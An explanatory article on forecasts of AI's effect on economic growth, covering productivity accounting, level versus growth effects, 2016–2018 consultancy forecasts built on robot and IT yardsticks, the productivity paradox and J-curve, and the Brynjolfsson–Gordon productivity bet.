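# How forecasts of AI's effect on economic growth changed, from the late 2010s to the era of AI agents

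## What a forecast of AI's effect on growth measures

Forecasts of AI's effect on economic growth estimate how much more an economy will produce because people and firms use AI. Economists, consultancies, banks, public institutions and AI companies have published them since about 2016. The lowest forecasts put the gain at less than a tenth of a percentage point a year, while the highest put total growth at more than 10 percent a year, several times the usual rate in rich countries. Much of that spread reflects disagreement over what AI can do and how fast firms will adopt it, but some of it arises because forecasters use different measures. They may estimate output per hour or total output, and report a yearly rate or a total over a decade.

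The technology also changed while the forecasts were coming out. Generative AI means systems that produce text, images or computer code on request. *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2025) dates the current era of generative AI from a neural network design that Google researchers published in 2017. The technology reached the general public with ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released the first well-known one, o1, in September 2024. An AI agent uses tools, such as a web browser or a programming environment, to carry out a task of many steps with little supervision. Agents for programming and office work came into wide commercial use in 2025. Forecasts from 2023 were therefore usually made with chatbots in mind, while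 those from 2026 may concern software that does a day's work alone.

### Output, productivity and capital

The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Glossary* defines gross domestic product (GDP) as the value of the final goods and services produced within the United States. GDP is the sum of household consumption, business investment, government spending, and exports minus imports. It can grow because people work more hours for reasons unrelated to technology, so most AI forecasts concern productivity instead.

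Labor productivity is inflation-adjusted output per hour worked. *The Dynamics Behind Artificial Intelligence's Impact on Productivity Growth* (Sytsma, 2025), a RAND primer, splits labor productivity growth into three parts: improvements in workers' skills, increases in the amount or quality of equipment per hour worked (capital deepening), and growth in total factor productivity (TFP), which means more output from the same hours, skills and equipment. Statisticians can't observe TFP directly, so they calculate its growth by subtracting the growth of labor and capital from the growth of output. As the Congressional Research Service's *Productivity Growth* (2025) points out, any error in measuring labor or capital therefore becomes an error in TFP.

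Written as a formula, with each share standing for a share of national income:

growth of labor productivity = TFP growth + capital's share × (growth of capital − growth of hours) + labor's share × growth of labor quality

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) reports that in 2025 the output of American private businesses outside farming grew 2.6 percent and hours worked grew 0.4 percent, so labor productivity grew 2.2 percent. Capital grew 2.7 percent, 2.3 points faster than hours. If capital receives about 40 percent of income, its faster growth contributed 0.9 points to labor productivity growth. Labor quality grew 0.6 percent and contributed about 0.4 points. TFP contributed the remaining 0.8 points. These contributions add up to 2.1 points rather than 2.2 because of rounding.

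The split matters for AI because buying many servers raises a firm's output per hour even if the firm has learned nothing new about how to produce. Sytsma warns that a temporary surge of investment can therefore give a misleading picture of an economy's long-term path. For this reason, many forecasters estimate TFP first.

### From TFP to labor productivity

Forecasters commonly convert a TFP gain into a labor productivity gain by dividing it by labor's share of income, about 0.6 in the United States. They do this because a more efficient economy attracts more capital. Suppose AI makes TFP grow 1.1 points a year faster. At first, with the same machines, output per hour also grows 1.1 points faster. But each machine now earns more, so firms keep buying machines until capital has grown in step with output and the return on capital has fallen back to its old level.

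If output per hour eventually grows x points faster, capital per hour does too, and since capital's share is 0.4, this adds 0.4x to the growth of output per hour. Adding the TFP gain of 1.1 points gives x = 1.1 + 0.4x, so x = 1.1 / 0.6, or about 1.8. *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025), by the AI developer Anthropic, uses the same relation in reverse, multiplying a labor productivity gain of 1.8 points by 0.6 to get a TFP gain of about 1.1.

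The additional 0.7 points come from capital deepening, which requires investment and takes time. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, treats capital as slow to adjust up to 2030, so part of AI's gain goes to the owners of existing capital as a higher return. Dividing by the labor share is therefore a long-run conversion, and it tends to give too high a figure over four or five years.

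### Level effects and growth effects

A level effect is a one-time rise in output relative to the path without AI, after which growth returns to its old rate. A growth effect is a lasting rise in the rate itself. The two can be hard to tell apart over a decade. The table follows three imaginary economies that all start at 100. The first grows 2 percent a year without AI. The second also gets a level effect of 10 percent, spread over the first ten years. The third instead gets a growth effect of half a percentage point a year.

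| Year | No AI | Level effect of 10 percent | Growth effect of 0.5 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 122 | 134 | 128 |
| 20 | 149 | 163 | 164 |
| 40 | 221 | 243 | 269 |

During the first ten years, the level effect adds about one percentage point to annual growth, twice as much as the growth effect. A comparison that ends there makes the level effect look larger, although the growth effect eventually raises output more. Many published forecasts end at about ten years, so a boost to "annual growth" in one of them may be a level effect that is still phasing in.

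The electric light bulb is the standard example of an invention that raises productivity growth only while it spreads. *Generative AI at the crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) explains that once the market for such an invention is full, output per hour stays permanently higher but its growth returns to the earlier rate. *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (Arnon, 2025), from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, forecasts nearly this pattern for AI. It puts GDP above its path without AI by 1.5 percent in 2035, nearly 3 percent in 2055 and 3.7 percent in 2075. The 2035 figure implies about 0.15 percentage points of extra growth a year until then, but the permanent addition to annual growth is less than 0.04 points.

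A growth effect requires an ongoing cause. The one usually proposed is faster invention, but even that may not be enough. In the model that Korinek and colleagues use, a one-time increase in research effort raises the stock of ideas in the long run but does not change its long-run growth rate.

### Yearly rates and totals

If growth goes from 2 to 3 percent, it has risen by one percentage point, or 50 percent. Because growth compounds, converting total growth over n years into a yearly rate requires taking an nth root, but for small totals, dividing by n gives nearly the same answer.

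| Figure | Arithmetic | Equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.66 percent more output after ten years | 1.0066^(1/10) = 1.0007 | about 0.07 points a year |
| 7 percent more output after ten years | 1.07^(1/10) = 1.0068 | about 0.7 points a year |
| 1.5 points a year for ten years | 1.015^10 = 1.16 | about 16 percent more output |
| Output doubles in 15 years | 2^(1/15) = 1.047 | growth of 4.7 percent a year |

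The last row, unlike the others, gives the economy's total growth, including growth that would have happened anyway. If output would have grown 2 percent a year without AI, then AI accounts for 2.7 percentage points of the 4.7 percent.

Mixing these forms can make one estimate look like several. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists more than a dozen forecasts, the lowest of which has "annual excess growth" of 0.07. Bontadini and colleagues, citing a survey of the same literature, give the lowest estimate as 0.12. Both numbers come from a single paper, whose author estimated a total TFP gain of about 0.7 percent over ten years. Dividing by ten gives 0.07 percentage points of TFP growth a year. Dividing again by 0.57, the labor share the author calculated for the industries most exposed to AI, gives 0.12 points of labor productivity growth a year. A reader who mistook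 the ten-year total for a yearly rate would overstate the estimate tenfold.

Forecasts that differ greatly can also look similar if the reader overlooks their units. A gain of 0.66 percent over ten years looks almost identical to a gain of 0.68 points a year, but the second comes to about 7 percent over the decade. A gain of 1 percent over five years looks only about 50 percent larger than 0.66 percent over ten, but it is about three times as large per year. Cunningham's column also contains the entries 18 and 30, which are growth rates of the whole economy in two models of very advanced AI and need to be converted before they can be compared with additions to productivity growth.

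### Building data centers and using AI

AI can raise GDP before it has made anyone more productive. When a company builds a data center to house the computers that run AI models, its spending on construction, power equipment and chips counts as investment. This spending is large enough to show in national figures. Fortune (2025) reported economist Jason Furman's calculation that information-processing equipment and software made up 4 percent of US GDP in the first half of 2025 and 92 percent of its growth. Furman added that other sectors would have grown somewhat more without the boom.

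Investment figures include imported goods, so statisticians subtract imports to keep foreign production out of GDP, as the Bureau of Economic Analysis (2025) explains. If a company spends $10 billion on a data center, including $6 billion on servers from Taiwan, investment rises by $10 billion, imports rise by $6 billion, and GDP rises by $4 billion. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) of the Federal Reserve found in *The AI Buildout and the Economy* that imports of computers and parts offset much of the gross investment in quarters when those imports rose sharply. Growth also depends on the change in spending. If the company spends the same $10 billion the next year, with the same imports, that spending adds nothing to the year's growth.

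The gain from using AI comes instead from higher productivity, as when an accountant closes the books in fewer hours or a small firm handles more orders with the same staff. This gain remains after construction ends. According to the Congressional Research Service, demand can drive growth in the short term, but long-term growth depends largely on what the economy can supply.

In practice, the two are hard to separate completely. A finished data center becomes part of the capital stock and raises labor productivity through capital deepening, whatever happens to TFP. Bontadini and colleagues add that the industry making the technology may also become more productive. They call this the "production effect" and distinguish it from the "use effect" in the rest of the economy. The size of the production effect depends on how large the industry is. Both effects are distinct from the demand created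 by construction, which may account for most of AI's effect in a forecast of next year's GDP.

### Forecasts, baselines, scenarios and revisions

A forecast in the strict sense is a statement of what its author expects to happen. A baseline is the path an institution treats as its central projection, such as the one a budget office would use to estimate future tax revenue. A scenario is a path worked out from stated assumptions, with no claim that the assumptions will hold. Korinek and colleagues write of theirs: "The scenarios are not predictions, and we attach no probabilities to them." Their model gives US GDP in 2030 as 1.6, 8.3 or 32 percent higher than without AI, depending on the assumptions about the technology and its use, and an average of the three would be meaningless.

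A number's label doesn't reliably show whether it is a forecast. Cunningham's summaries include a "baseline" scenario in which growth reaches about 18 percent a year, but "baseline" only distinguishes it from an even faster scenario. Anthropic's figure of 1.8 points is a borderline case. It rests on the assumptions that AI spreads through the whole American economy within ten years and that it gets no better than it was in late 2025, and the company calls the result an exercise, not a prediction. People have still quoted such numbers as forecasts.

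A forecaster revises a forecast when it changes its estimate of the same quantity over a comparable period. Anthropic, for example, lowered its estimate of 1.8 percentage points of labor productivity growth a year to between 1.0 and 1.2 after accounting for how often its AI model, Claude, fails at the tasks people give it, as The Decoder reported. If a bank publishes a high figure and a university later publishes a low one, the two forecasters disagree, but neither has revised its forecast. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2025) corrected a measurement of the past when it raised its figure for TFP growth in American private business in 2024 from 1.3 to 1.5 percent. That correction is not a revised forecast, although it may lead a forecaster to revise one.

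Cunningham lists two sets of estimates from the OECD, the organization of mostly rich countries, about six months apart. The earlier range is 0.25 to 0.6 and the later is 0.4 to 1.3. Part of the difference arises because the earlier range is for TFP and the later is for labor productivity. *Miracle or Myth* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2024) also gave the earlier range as labor productivity, 0.4 to 0.9. In that unit, the lower end stayed the same and the upper end rose to 1.3. But the later study covered more countries and used different scenarios, so even that increase is not clearly a revision.

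## Industrial robots and earlier machines as the yardstick, 2015 to 2019

To forecast by historical comparison, economists take the percentage points a year that an earlier technology, such as steam engines, computers or robots, has been measured to add to growth. They then decide whether AI will add more or less and apply the result to future output. The method suited the years around 2016 because AI had almost no economic record of its own. According to *The macroeconomic impact of artificial intelligence* (2018), a technical report by the accounting and consulting firm PwC, no data series directly measured the use of AI by country or industry. Industrial robots did have a record, and they were recent, were used in many countries, and did jobs that people had done before.

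### What robots did for productivity, jobs and wages

Graetz and Michaels (2018), in *Robots at work*, studied industries in 17 countries from 1993 to 2007 to see whether productivity rose faster where firms added more robots per hour worked. A simple comparison could mislead, since an industry may buy robots because it is already doing well. Graetz and Michaels therefore looked for an instrumental variable, something that made an industry likely to buy robots but did not otherwise affect its productivity. An early version of the paper used the tasks that workers in each industry had performed before robots were common. An industry with a lot of welding, for instance, was likely to buy robots whether or not business was good.

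Graetz and Michaels estimated that robots contributed about 0.36 percentage points to annual labor productivity growth. The manuscript they deposited before publication has 0.37. The early version also has 0.37, but for the growth of whole economies, and AI forecasters used that figure. Over 14 years, 0.36 points a year adds up to about 5 percent more output per hour. Robots also raised total factor productivity and lowered prices. They did not significantly reduce total employment, although low-skilled workers' share of it fell.

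In *Robots and Jobs*, Acemoglu and Restrepo compared US commuting zones, areas within which people live and work, by how exposed each was to robots. One more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of the population in work by 0.18 to 0.34 percentage points and wages by 0.25 to 0.5 percent. The most exposed zones had followed the same trends as the others before 1990, so an older local decline probably doesn't explain the result. MIT Sloan gives the later, published estimates as 0.2 percentage points for employment and 0.42 percent for wages, with about 400,000 jobs lost.

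The two papers disagree more about jobs than about productivity, since a factory can produce more per hour while the surrounding town has fewer jobs. This matters for growth forecasts because saved labor adds to output only if the displaced workers produce something else. Otherwise, output per hour rises but total output may barely change.

### Scaling a robot figure up to AI

Chen, Christensen and colleagues (2016), in *Global Economic Impacts Associated with Artificial Intelligence*, applied the robot estimate in the most literal way. They worked for Analysis Group, an economic consultancy, and Facebook paid for the study. They assumed that AI would contribute 0.37 points a year in high-income countries, as robots had, and multiplied this by those countries' projected GDP, which sums to about $602 trillion over 2016 to 2025:

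0.0037 × $602 trillion = $2.23 trillion

This calculation's only assumption about AI is that it will matter as much as robots did, and that assumption determines the result. When Chen and colleagues substituted the 0.79 points they attributed to information technology, they got $4.78 trillion. For broadband internet, they got between $1.49 trillion and $5.89 trillion, depending on whose estimate of broadband's effect they used.

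They settled on a range of $1.49 trillion to $2.95 trillion. The IT figure seemed too high to them because it would have required AI to become as important within ten years as the entire IT sector of the 1990s. They favored the comparison with robots partly because they expected AI, too, to be concentrated in a few sectors. They also pointed out that the robot result fell between estimates they had already judged too low and too high, but that isn't independent evidence for it.

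Chen and colleagues also understated the gain their assumption implies, because they counted each year's gain once and did not carry it forward. An extra 0.37 percentage points of growth a year leaves output about 3.7 percent higher after ten years. Carrying the gains forward gives about $2.4 trillion in 2025 alone and roughly $12.5 trillion over the decade, more than five times their figure.

A forecaster who expects AI to reach more of the economy than robots did also needs a multiplier. Suppose robots affected industries producing a fifth of output, AI will affect industries producing three fifths, and the gain within each affected industry is the same. The contribution to growth then triples, from 0.37 to 1.11 percentage points a year. Data from 17 countries support the 0.37 figure, but the tripling depends entirely on guesses about how much of the economy AI will affect and how large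 the gains will be there.

### How the consultancies built their forecasts

The McKinsey Global Institute, the research arm of the consultancy McKinsey, published *A future that works* in January 2017. *Harnessing automation for a future that works* (2017), a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, gives the report's main result, that automation could raise global productivity growth by 0.8 to 1.4 percent annually. In a chart, McKinsey (2024) set that range, which covers 2015 to 2065, beside the contributions of steam engines (0.3 points a year from 1850 to 1910), robots (0.4) and IT (0.6 from 1995 to 2005). The robot and IT figures come from two papers that Chen and colleagues had also used. But McKinsey used them only for comparison, and based its forecast on estimates of which work activities machines could perform and how quickly firms would adopt them. The chart's range for 2015 to 2030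 is much wider, at 0.3 to 2.2 points, because the timing of adoption matters more over a short period.

Accenture's 2016 press release, *Artificial Intelligence Poised to Double Annual Economic Growth Rate*, said that AI could double growth in 12 developed economies by 2035. The underlying study, Purdy and Daugherty's *Why artificial intelligence is the future of growth*, used modeling by Accenture and the consultancy Frontier Economics. PwC published its forecast, *Sizing the prize*, in June 2017 and a technical report explaining the method in 2018. The table converts the four forecasts into approximate yearly additions.

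| Forecast | Published result | Points a year | Role of earlier machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | $1.49–2.95 trillion in total, 2016–2025 | 0.25–0.37 | Input |
| Purdy and Daugherty | US output 35 percent higher in 2035 | about 1.6 | None among the stated inputs |
| McKinsey | Productivity growth 0.8–1.4 points higher, 2015–2065 | 0.8–1.4 | Benchmark |
| PwC | World GDP up to 14 percent higher in 2030 | about 1 | Input to the productivity estimate |

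PwC used the past less visibly than Chen and colleagues did. Its economists lacked data on AI, so they used historical data on broader categories of capital that include AI technologies to estimate how much productivity rose when industries had more of that capital. They used one country to represent each region, such as Argentina for Latin America, and combined the results with projections of job automation and investment in AI. But 58 percent of the gain PwC projected for 2030, $9.1 trillion out of $15.7 trillion, came from consumers buying better and more personalized products. To estimate that part, PwC relied on ratings of nearly 300 possible uses of AI, which its own specialists had drawn up with the research organization Fraunhofer.

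Purdy and Daugherty argued that if AI were like earlier inventions, it would bring some growth but no transformation. They instead treated it as a new factor of production alongside capital and labor. Their model, adapted from one by the economist Robin Hanson, divides work into tasks that either a person or an AI system can do. They drew on a 2013 study by Frey and Osborne for the share of tasks open to machines, and assumed that AI would take over half of the tasks it technically could.

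They forecast US output of $23.8 trillion in 2035 without AI. If AI only raises TFP, as earlier technologies did, it adds $0.9 trillion to that output, or about 0.2 percentage points a year to growth, which is less than the contribution of robots. Treating AI as a new factor of production adds another $7.4 trillion, about nine tenths of the total forecast gain.

The consultancies were optimistic about employment. Purdy and Daugherty assumed that it would stay constant in the long run. According to PwC's comparison of the studies, McKinsey assumed that displaced workers would return to work and be as productive as in 2014. Neither forecast included lasting job losses like those Acemoglu and Restrepo found in American commuting zones.

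The forecasts also differ over whether AI's contribution comes on top of normal growth. The 0.37 points from robots were part of the growth that countries recorded, and made up about a tenth of it according to Chen and colleagues. If AI only replaces robots and computers as a source of growth, it could contribute a full point a year while total growth stays the same. PwC observed that McKinsey did not say whether its 0.8 to 1.4 points were additional to the 1.8 percent productivity growth that past trends suggested. Accenture and PwC both added AI's effect to a baseline, but PwC conceded that its baseline projected past technological change forward and so already included some AI.

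In 2018 the McKinsey Global Institute modeled AI adoption in more detail than Chen and colleagues, who had assumed in one of their calculations that AI would follow broadband's adoption path. McKinsey simulated how countries, companies and individuals would take up AI and what disruption they might face. The ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, published a paper on this work (ITU, 2018).

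Most of the money for these forecasts came from businesses with an interest in AI. Like Facebook, Google sponsored a study, the Economist Intelligence Unit's *Risks and rewards*, which set out scenarios to 2030. PwC wrote that it was using its own findings to advise clients. These interests are a reason to examine closely the inputs that forecasters chose by judgment, such as Accenture's 50 percent uptake, though they don't make the numbers wrong.

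### The premises applied to software

The early forecasts relied on some mix of three assumptions: that AI is capital that takes over tasks, that it would spread as earlier machines had, and that forecasters knew which part of the economy it would affect. These assumptions were reasonable for robots but fit less well with software that costs little to copy and can do office work.

A carmaker that wants twice as much welding needs about twice as many robots, so the number of robots is a fair guide to the work they do. An AI developer can offer one trained model to a million offices without retraining it, so the gain from AI is less closely tied to the number of machines that firms buy, and AI has no obvious equivalent of productivity per robot. AI still needs capital, because running a model for each user takes chips and electricity.

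Software may also assist workers without replacing them, and data on robots was of little use in estimating the value of that assistance. McKinsey counted only the gains from replacing labor. PwC counted both, and estimated that in North America replacement would raise GDP by 5.7 percent and assistance by 0.8 percent. Accenture's figures for the United States were closer together, at 16.9 percent for automation and 14.1 percent for assistance to existing labor and capital.

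The belief that AI will take effect as fast as earlier technologies did has two problems. First, Chen and colleagues modeled AI's adoption from 2016 to 2025 on broadband's, which rose from almost nothing to about 20 subscriptions per 100 people in rich countries between 1997 and 2007. But AI software runs on existing computers, phones and connections, so access to it can spread faster, even if firms need years to reorganize around it, as the delayed-payoff explanation holds. Second, earlier technologies did not add to growth at a constant rate. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate that IT capital contributed 1.02 percentage points a year to American growth from 1995 to 2000 but only 0.49 from 2000 to 2007, so a forecaster's choice of years can double or halve the yardstick.

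The affected share of the economy proved the least secure of the three. Chen and colleagues expected targeted uses in particular sectors over the following decade, but generative AI reached writing, programming and analysis, which occur in almost every sector. Accenture's shares came from 2013 research, and PwC deliberately excluded technologies that nobody had yet conceived. A larger share would raise a robot-based forecast in proportion only if the gain per task stayed the same, and the robot data provide no evidence that drafting a contract with software saves as much as welding a car door with a robot. McKinsey revisited the share of work open to automation in 2023. Aghion and Bunel still used the historical method in 2024, with electricity and IT as the yardsticks.

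As of late 2026, the decade that Chen and colleagues covered is over, and PwC's target year is four years away. Among newer estimates for the United States, the Penn Wharton Budget Model's is far below PwC's 14 percent, even for 2035, while the fastest scenario by Korinek and colleagues is more than twice as high. A slow start doesn't refute PwC's forecast, because its economists assumed that adoption would begin slowly and then speed up. Even in their slow case, in which the adoption expected for 2030 arrives only in 2040, AI raises world GDP by 9.8 percent in 2030. But their main forecast for North America, a gain of 14.5 percent by 2030, now looks hard to reach. If little of that gain had arrived by 2025, AI would have to add about 2.7 percentage points to growth in each of the next five years, which is more than the 2.2 percent that American labor productivity grew from all sources in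 2025.

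## The productivity paradox and the delayed payoff

Like PwC, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2017) expected AI's gains to start slowly, and their paper, *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox*, made the best-known argument for such a delay. They began by asking why productivity growth had slowed while AI was improving fast. In a standard test of labeling photographs, programs' error rate fell from over 30 percent in 2010 to less than 5 percent in 2016, about the human rate. Yet American labor productivity grew only 1.3 percent a year from 2005 to 2016, compared with 2.8 percent from 1995 to 2004. Productivity growth also slowed in 28 of 29 other countries with comparable data. The economist Robert Solow had similarly remarked in 1987 that computers seemed to be everywhere except in the productivity statistics.

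The slowdown was already affecting forecasts. Between 2016 and 2017 the Congressional Budget Office, which prepares budget projections for Congress, cut its ten-year forecast of annual labor productivity growth from 1.8 to 1.5 percent.

### Four explanations

In the 2019 version of their paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues considered four explanations. One was that AI might matter less than enthusiasts believed, as had happened with nuclear power and supersonic passenger jets. Another was mismeasurement, because smartphones and social networks give people benefits that cost little and so barely register in GDP. But several studies had found this effect too small to account for the slowdown, and statisticians had also missed some benefits of earlier inventions.

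Under the redistribution explanation, a few firms capture the gains while others waste resources competing for them. Two of AI's most profitable uses at the time, online ad targeting and automated trading, often benefit one firm at another's expense. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found some indirect evidence for this explanation, such as widening gaps between leading and average firms, but no proof that the waste was large enough to cancel the gains.

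"Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox" (2017) favored implementation lags as the explanation: AI's promise was real, but firms needed years to realize it. This would explain why productivity growth was slow even as AI advanced. But the hopes for AI could still have been false, since a technology with a delayed payoff and one with no payoff look the same in the early years.

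### The argument for lags

The argument's first premise is that slow productivity growth in one decade is a poor guide to growth in the next. In American data since 1948, an extra percentage point of annual labor productivity growth in one decade was associated with less than 0.1 extra points in the following decade. The 50 observations are overlapping ten-year periods from less than 70 years of data, so they provide less evidence than 50 independent observations would. The finding weakens the case for assuming the slowdown will continue, but it gives no reason to expect growth to accelerate.

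For that, Brynjolfsson and colleagues turned to technologies that already existed. American firms employed 3.5 million drivers in 2016, out of 122 million private workers outside farming. If driverless vehicles let 1.5 million drivers do the same work, 120 million workers could produce what 122 million had before:

122 / 120 = 1.017

Output per worker would rise 1.7 percent over ten years, or about 0.17 percentage points a year. Replacing 60 percent of call center workers would add another 1 percent in total. These gains from single uses are small, and the economists expected more from AI as a general purpose technology, one that spreads widely, keeps improving and prompts further inventions.

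Such technologies have historically been slow to raise productivity, for two reasons. Firms need time to buy enough of the new equipment to affect national figures. Computers reached their long-run share of business equipment, about 5 percent, only in the late 1980s, more than 25 years after the integrated circuit was invented. Firms must also reorganize. About half of American factories still had no electricity in 1919, some 30 years after the shift to alternating current began, and many of the early adopters used it only as a cheaper source of power. The largest gains came when managers gave each machine its own motor, which let them arrange the factory around the flow of materials. An earlier study by Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt found that the productivity benefits of firms' computer investments peaked after about seven years.

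These examples support the claim that a large payoff can take decades. They are less useful for estimating how likely such a payoff is, because economists choose them from technologies that eventually succeeded.

### The productivity J-curve

A lag can also distort measured productivity. Suppose a firm pays employees to redesign its work around AI. Statisticians count the employees' hours as an input but rarely count the new way of working as an output, although they would have counted an office building if the same employees had built one. Measured productivity is therefore too low. Later, the new way of working helps the firm produce more. Because statisticians left it out of the capital figures, they attribute the extra output to total factor productivity (TFP), and measured productivity is too high. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) named this pattern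 after its shape on a graph, a dip followed by a rise. The uncounted asset is a form of intangible capital, which includes training, reorganization and new business processes.

In a hypothetical economy, 100 units of labor and machines produce 100 units of output each year. In years 1 to 5, firms divert 2 percent of these inputs to reorganization, which statisticians do not count as output. Each unit of reorganization permanently adds 0.2 units to annual output, starting the following year. In year 6, the reorganization is complete and all inputs return to ordinary production.

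| Year | Inputs diverted | Reorganization already done | Measured output | Output including reorganization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 98.0 | 100.0 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 98.4 | 100.4 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 98.8 | 100.8 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 | 99.2 | 101.2 |
| 5 | 2 | 8 | 99.6 | 101.6 |
| 6 to 10 | 0 | 10 | 102.0 | 102.0 |

True TFP never changes here, because all the extra output is a return on capital that firms paid to create. Measured TFP is 2 percent too low in year 1 and 2 percent too high from year 6. Measured output falls short by a total of 6 units over the first five years, and the economy doesn't make up the shortfall until the end of year 8.

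Measured growth turns negative only in year 1, when the diversion begins. In years 2 to 5 measured productivity is still too low, but it is growing. Hidden investment holds down measured growth only while that investment is itself growing quickly, as a formula in Syverson (2022), a set of slides on the J-curve, makes explicit:

true TFP growth = (1 − η) × measured TFP growth + η × (growth of intangible investment − growth of capital)

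Here η is intangible investment's share of total output, including that investment. The formula assumes that the stock of intangible capital grows as fast as ordinary capital. Suppose η is 2 percent, measured TFP grows 1 percent a year and capital grows 3 percent. If intangible investment grows 20 percent a year, true TFP growth is 0.98 + 0.02 × 17, or 1.32 percent, so measured growth is about 0.3 percentage points too low. If intangible investment stops growing, true TFP growth is 0.92 percent, so measured growth is slightly too high.

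### Evidence from computers and factories

The three economists used stock prices to estimate unrecorded capital. If investors value a firm at more than its recorded assets, the difference may be intangible capital. Earlier research had linked each dollar of computer hardware and software to about $12 of market value, with a wide margin of error. Syverson and his co-authors used a ratio of 10 in their main calculation and tried values as low as 2. The method may overestimate intangible capital, because a high stock price can also reflect market power or investors' excessive optimism.

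With this adjustment, Brynjolfsson and colleagues put American TFP 15.9 percent above the official level at the end of 2017. Most of the gap came from software. If the gap built up over almost 50 years, as the hardware part did, it amounts to about 0.3 percentage points of growth a year. Research and development also creates a lot of intangible capital, but correcting for that capital changed little because firms had invested in R&D at a steady rate for decades.

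The adjustment does not explain the slowdown that prompted the theory. To explain it, the understatement would have had to grow around 2004. Syverson found that the adjusted figures showed an even larger slowdown, at least through 2018. He also thought AI investment before 2020 was probably too small to affect national totals. That leaves the simpler claim that most of AI's benefits had not yet arrived.

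More recent studies look for the dip inside firms. *Unveiling the J-curve* (Bijnens, Konings and Putseys, 2025) compared firms before and after bursts of spending on intangibles and found that standard measures understated TFP by about 3 percent over seven years. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studied AI itself, using Census Bureau surveys of American manufacturers for 2017 and 2021. Plants whose AI use was one standard deviation higher had 1.33 percent lower TFP than otherwise similar plants.

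Good managers may be more likely to adopt AI, which would make the productivity loss look smaller than it is. McElheran and colleagues therefore also used an instrumental variable, as Graetz and Michaels had for robots. They compared plants whose managers reported a lack of AI expertise with plants whose managers did not, assuming that this lack affects productivity only through AI use. The estimated loss rose to about 44 percent. That figure applies to plants on the margin of adopting AI, about 3 percent of the sample, so it would be a poor input for a national forecast. When they followed firms from 2012 to 2017 instead, they found a loss of about 2 percent.

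Firms that used AI by 2017 grew faster from then until 2021 in sales, employment and output per worker. But this comparison covers only firms that survived, so it probably overstates the size and certainty of the payoff. The data also predate generative AI, and McElheran and colleagues could not determine when the gains began to exceed the losses. *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 22.8 percent of plants used any AI in 2021.

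The factory results also differ from the 2021 model, in which firms build a valuable asset that statisticians overlook. McElheran and colleagues attribute the early losses mainly to real disruption, such as growing stocks of half-finished goods. At older plants, about half of the loss came from abandoning management practices that had worked well, including reviews of performance measures with frontline workers. Those practices were an asset, and AI may not make up for their loss.

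### Gordon's objection and the bet

Robert Gordon of Northwestern University, a prominent critic of technological optimism, thinks slow growth is normal and the slowdown needs no special explanation. He points out that labor productivity grew 0.8 percentage points a year faster in the eight decades before 1972 than in the four decades after. Brynjolfsson, Benzell and Rock (2020) summarize his view of the 1995 to 2004 boom as a one-time gain from installing computers across the economy. Gordon did not expect small robots, big data or driverless vehicles to speed up growth much.

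Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that one technology can bring several waves of growth. After the spread of electricity and the combustion engine, American productivity growth sped up from 1915 to 1924, slowed until 1932, and then averaged 2.7 percent a year from 1933 to 1940. AI could similarly start a second wave of the computer age, though a single precedent shows only that this is possible, not that it is likely. Gordon (2018), in *Why Has Economic Growth Slowed When Innovation Appears to be Accelerating?*, calculated that American GDP growth fell from 3.2 percent a year in 1970–2006 to 1.4 percent in 2006–2016, and that weaker productivity accounted for only half of the fall, so a productivity boom would leave the other causes in place.

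Brynjolfsson and Gordon turned their disagreement into a public bet on the website Long Bets. According to *The coming productivity growth* (2021), Brynjolfsson wins if productivity growth in American private business outside farming averages more than 1.8 percent a year from the first quarter of 2020 to the last quarter of 2029, and Gordon wins otherwise.

Brynjolfsson is ahead in his bet that productivity growth will average more than 1.8 percent a year this decade. *AI真的提高了生产力了吗* ("Has AI really raised productivity?"), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai (Feng, 2026), reports that in July 2026 Jason Furman, a former chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, put average labor productivity growth since the end of 2019 at 2.1 percent. For the decade's average to drop to 1.8 percent, growth would have to fall to about 1.3 percent a year for the rest of the decade.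 That was the pace from 2005 to 2016, so a full return to that slump would leave the bet close to a tie. The 14 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will Private Nonfarm business productivity growth average over 1.8 percent per year* gave Brynjolfsson a 66 percent chance of winning, which looks low given this arithmetic.

A win would not prove that AI caused the growth, since the terms do not mention AI. Syverson (2026) dates the start of the faster trend, about 2.2 percent a year compared with 1.5 percent in the 2010s, to mid-2022, when AI investment was still small relative to the economy. Americans were also changing jobs and starting businesses more often as the pandemic eased. If AI was on the downward part of its J-curve during those years, it would have lowered measured growth.

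### What would count against a lag

Syverson warns that if measured growth stays slow even after AI is broadly adopted, this would not show that AI has no effect. He and his co-authors found that earlier technologies could make productivity look too low for well over a decade. This may be true, but it allows a forecaster to explain away almost any disappointing result. Comparisons between industries have the same problem. Syverson found that industries using more AI had a somewhat larger pickup in productivity, although the link could be due to chance. A forecaster could have explained a negative link as the early dip in measured productivity.

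The J-curve can explain only a limited amount of missing growth. To hide one percentage point of growth a year, firms would have to increase their unmeasured investment each year by about 1 percent of output. After ten years, that investment would take up about a tenth of output more than it did at the start. That much training and redesign would show up in how employees spend their time and what firms pay consultants. For comparison, Syverson estimated in 2022 that if each dollar of AI investment in Australia came with $5 of intangibles, the country's GDP was 0.4 percent higher than reported. If surveys found unmeasured investment of that size and it had stopped growing, it could not be hiding rapid economic growth.

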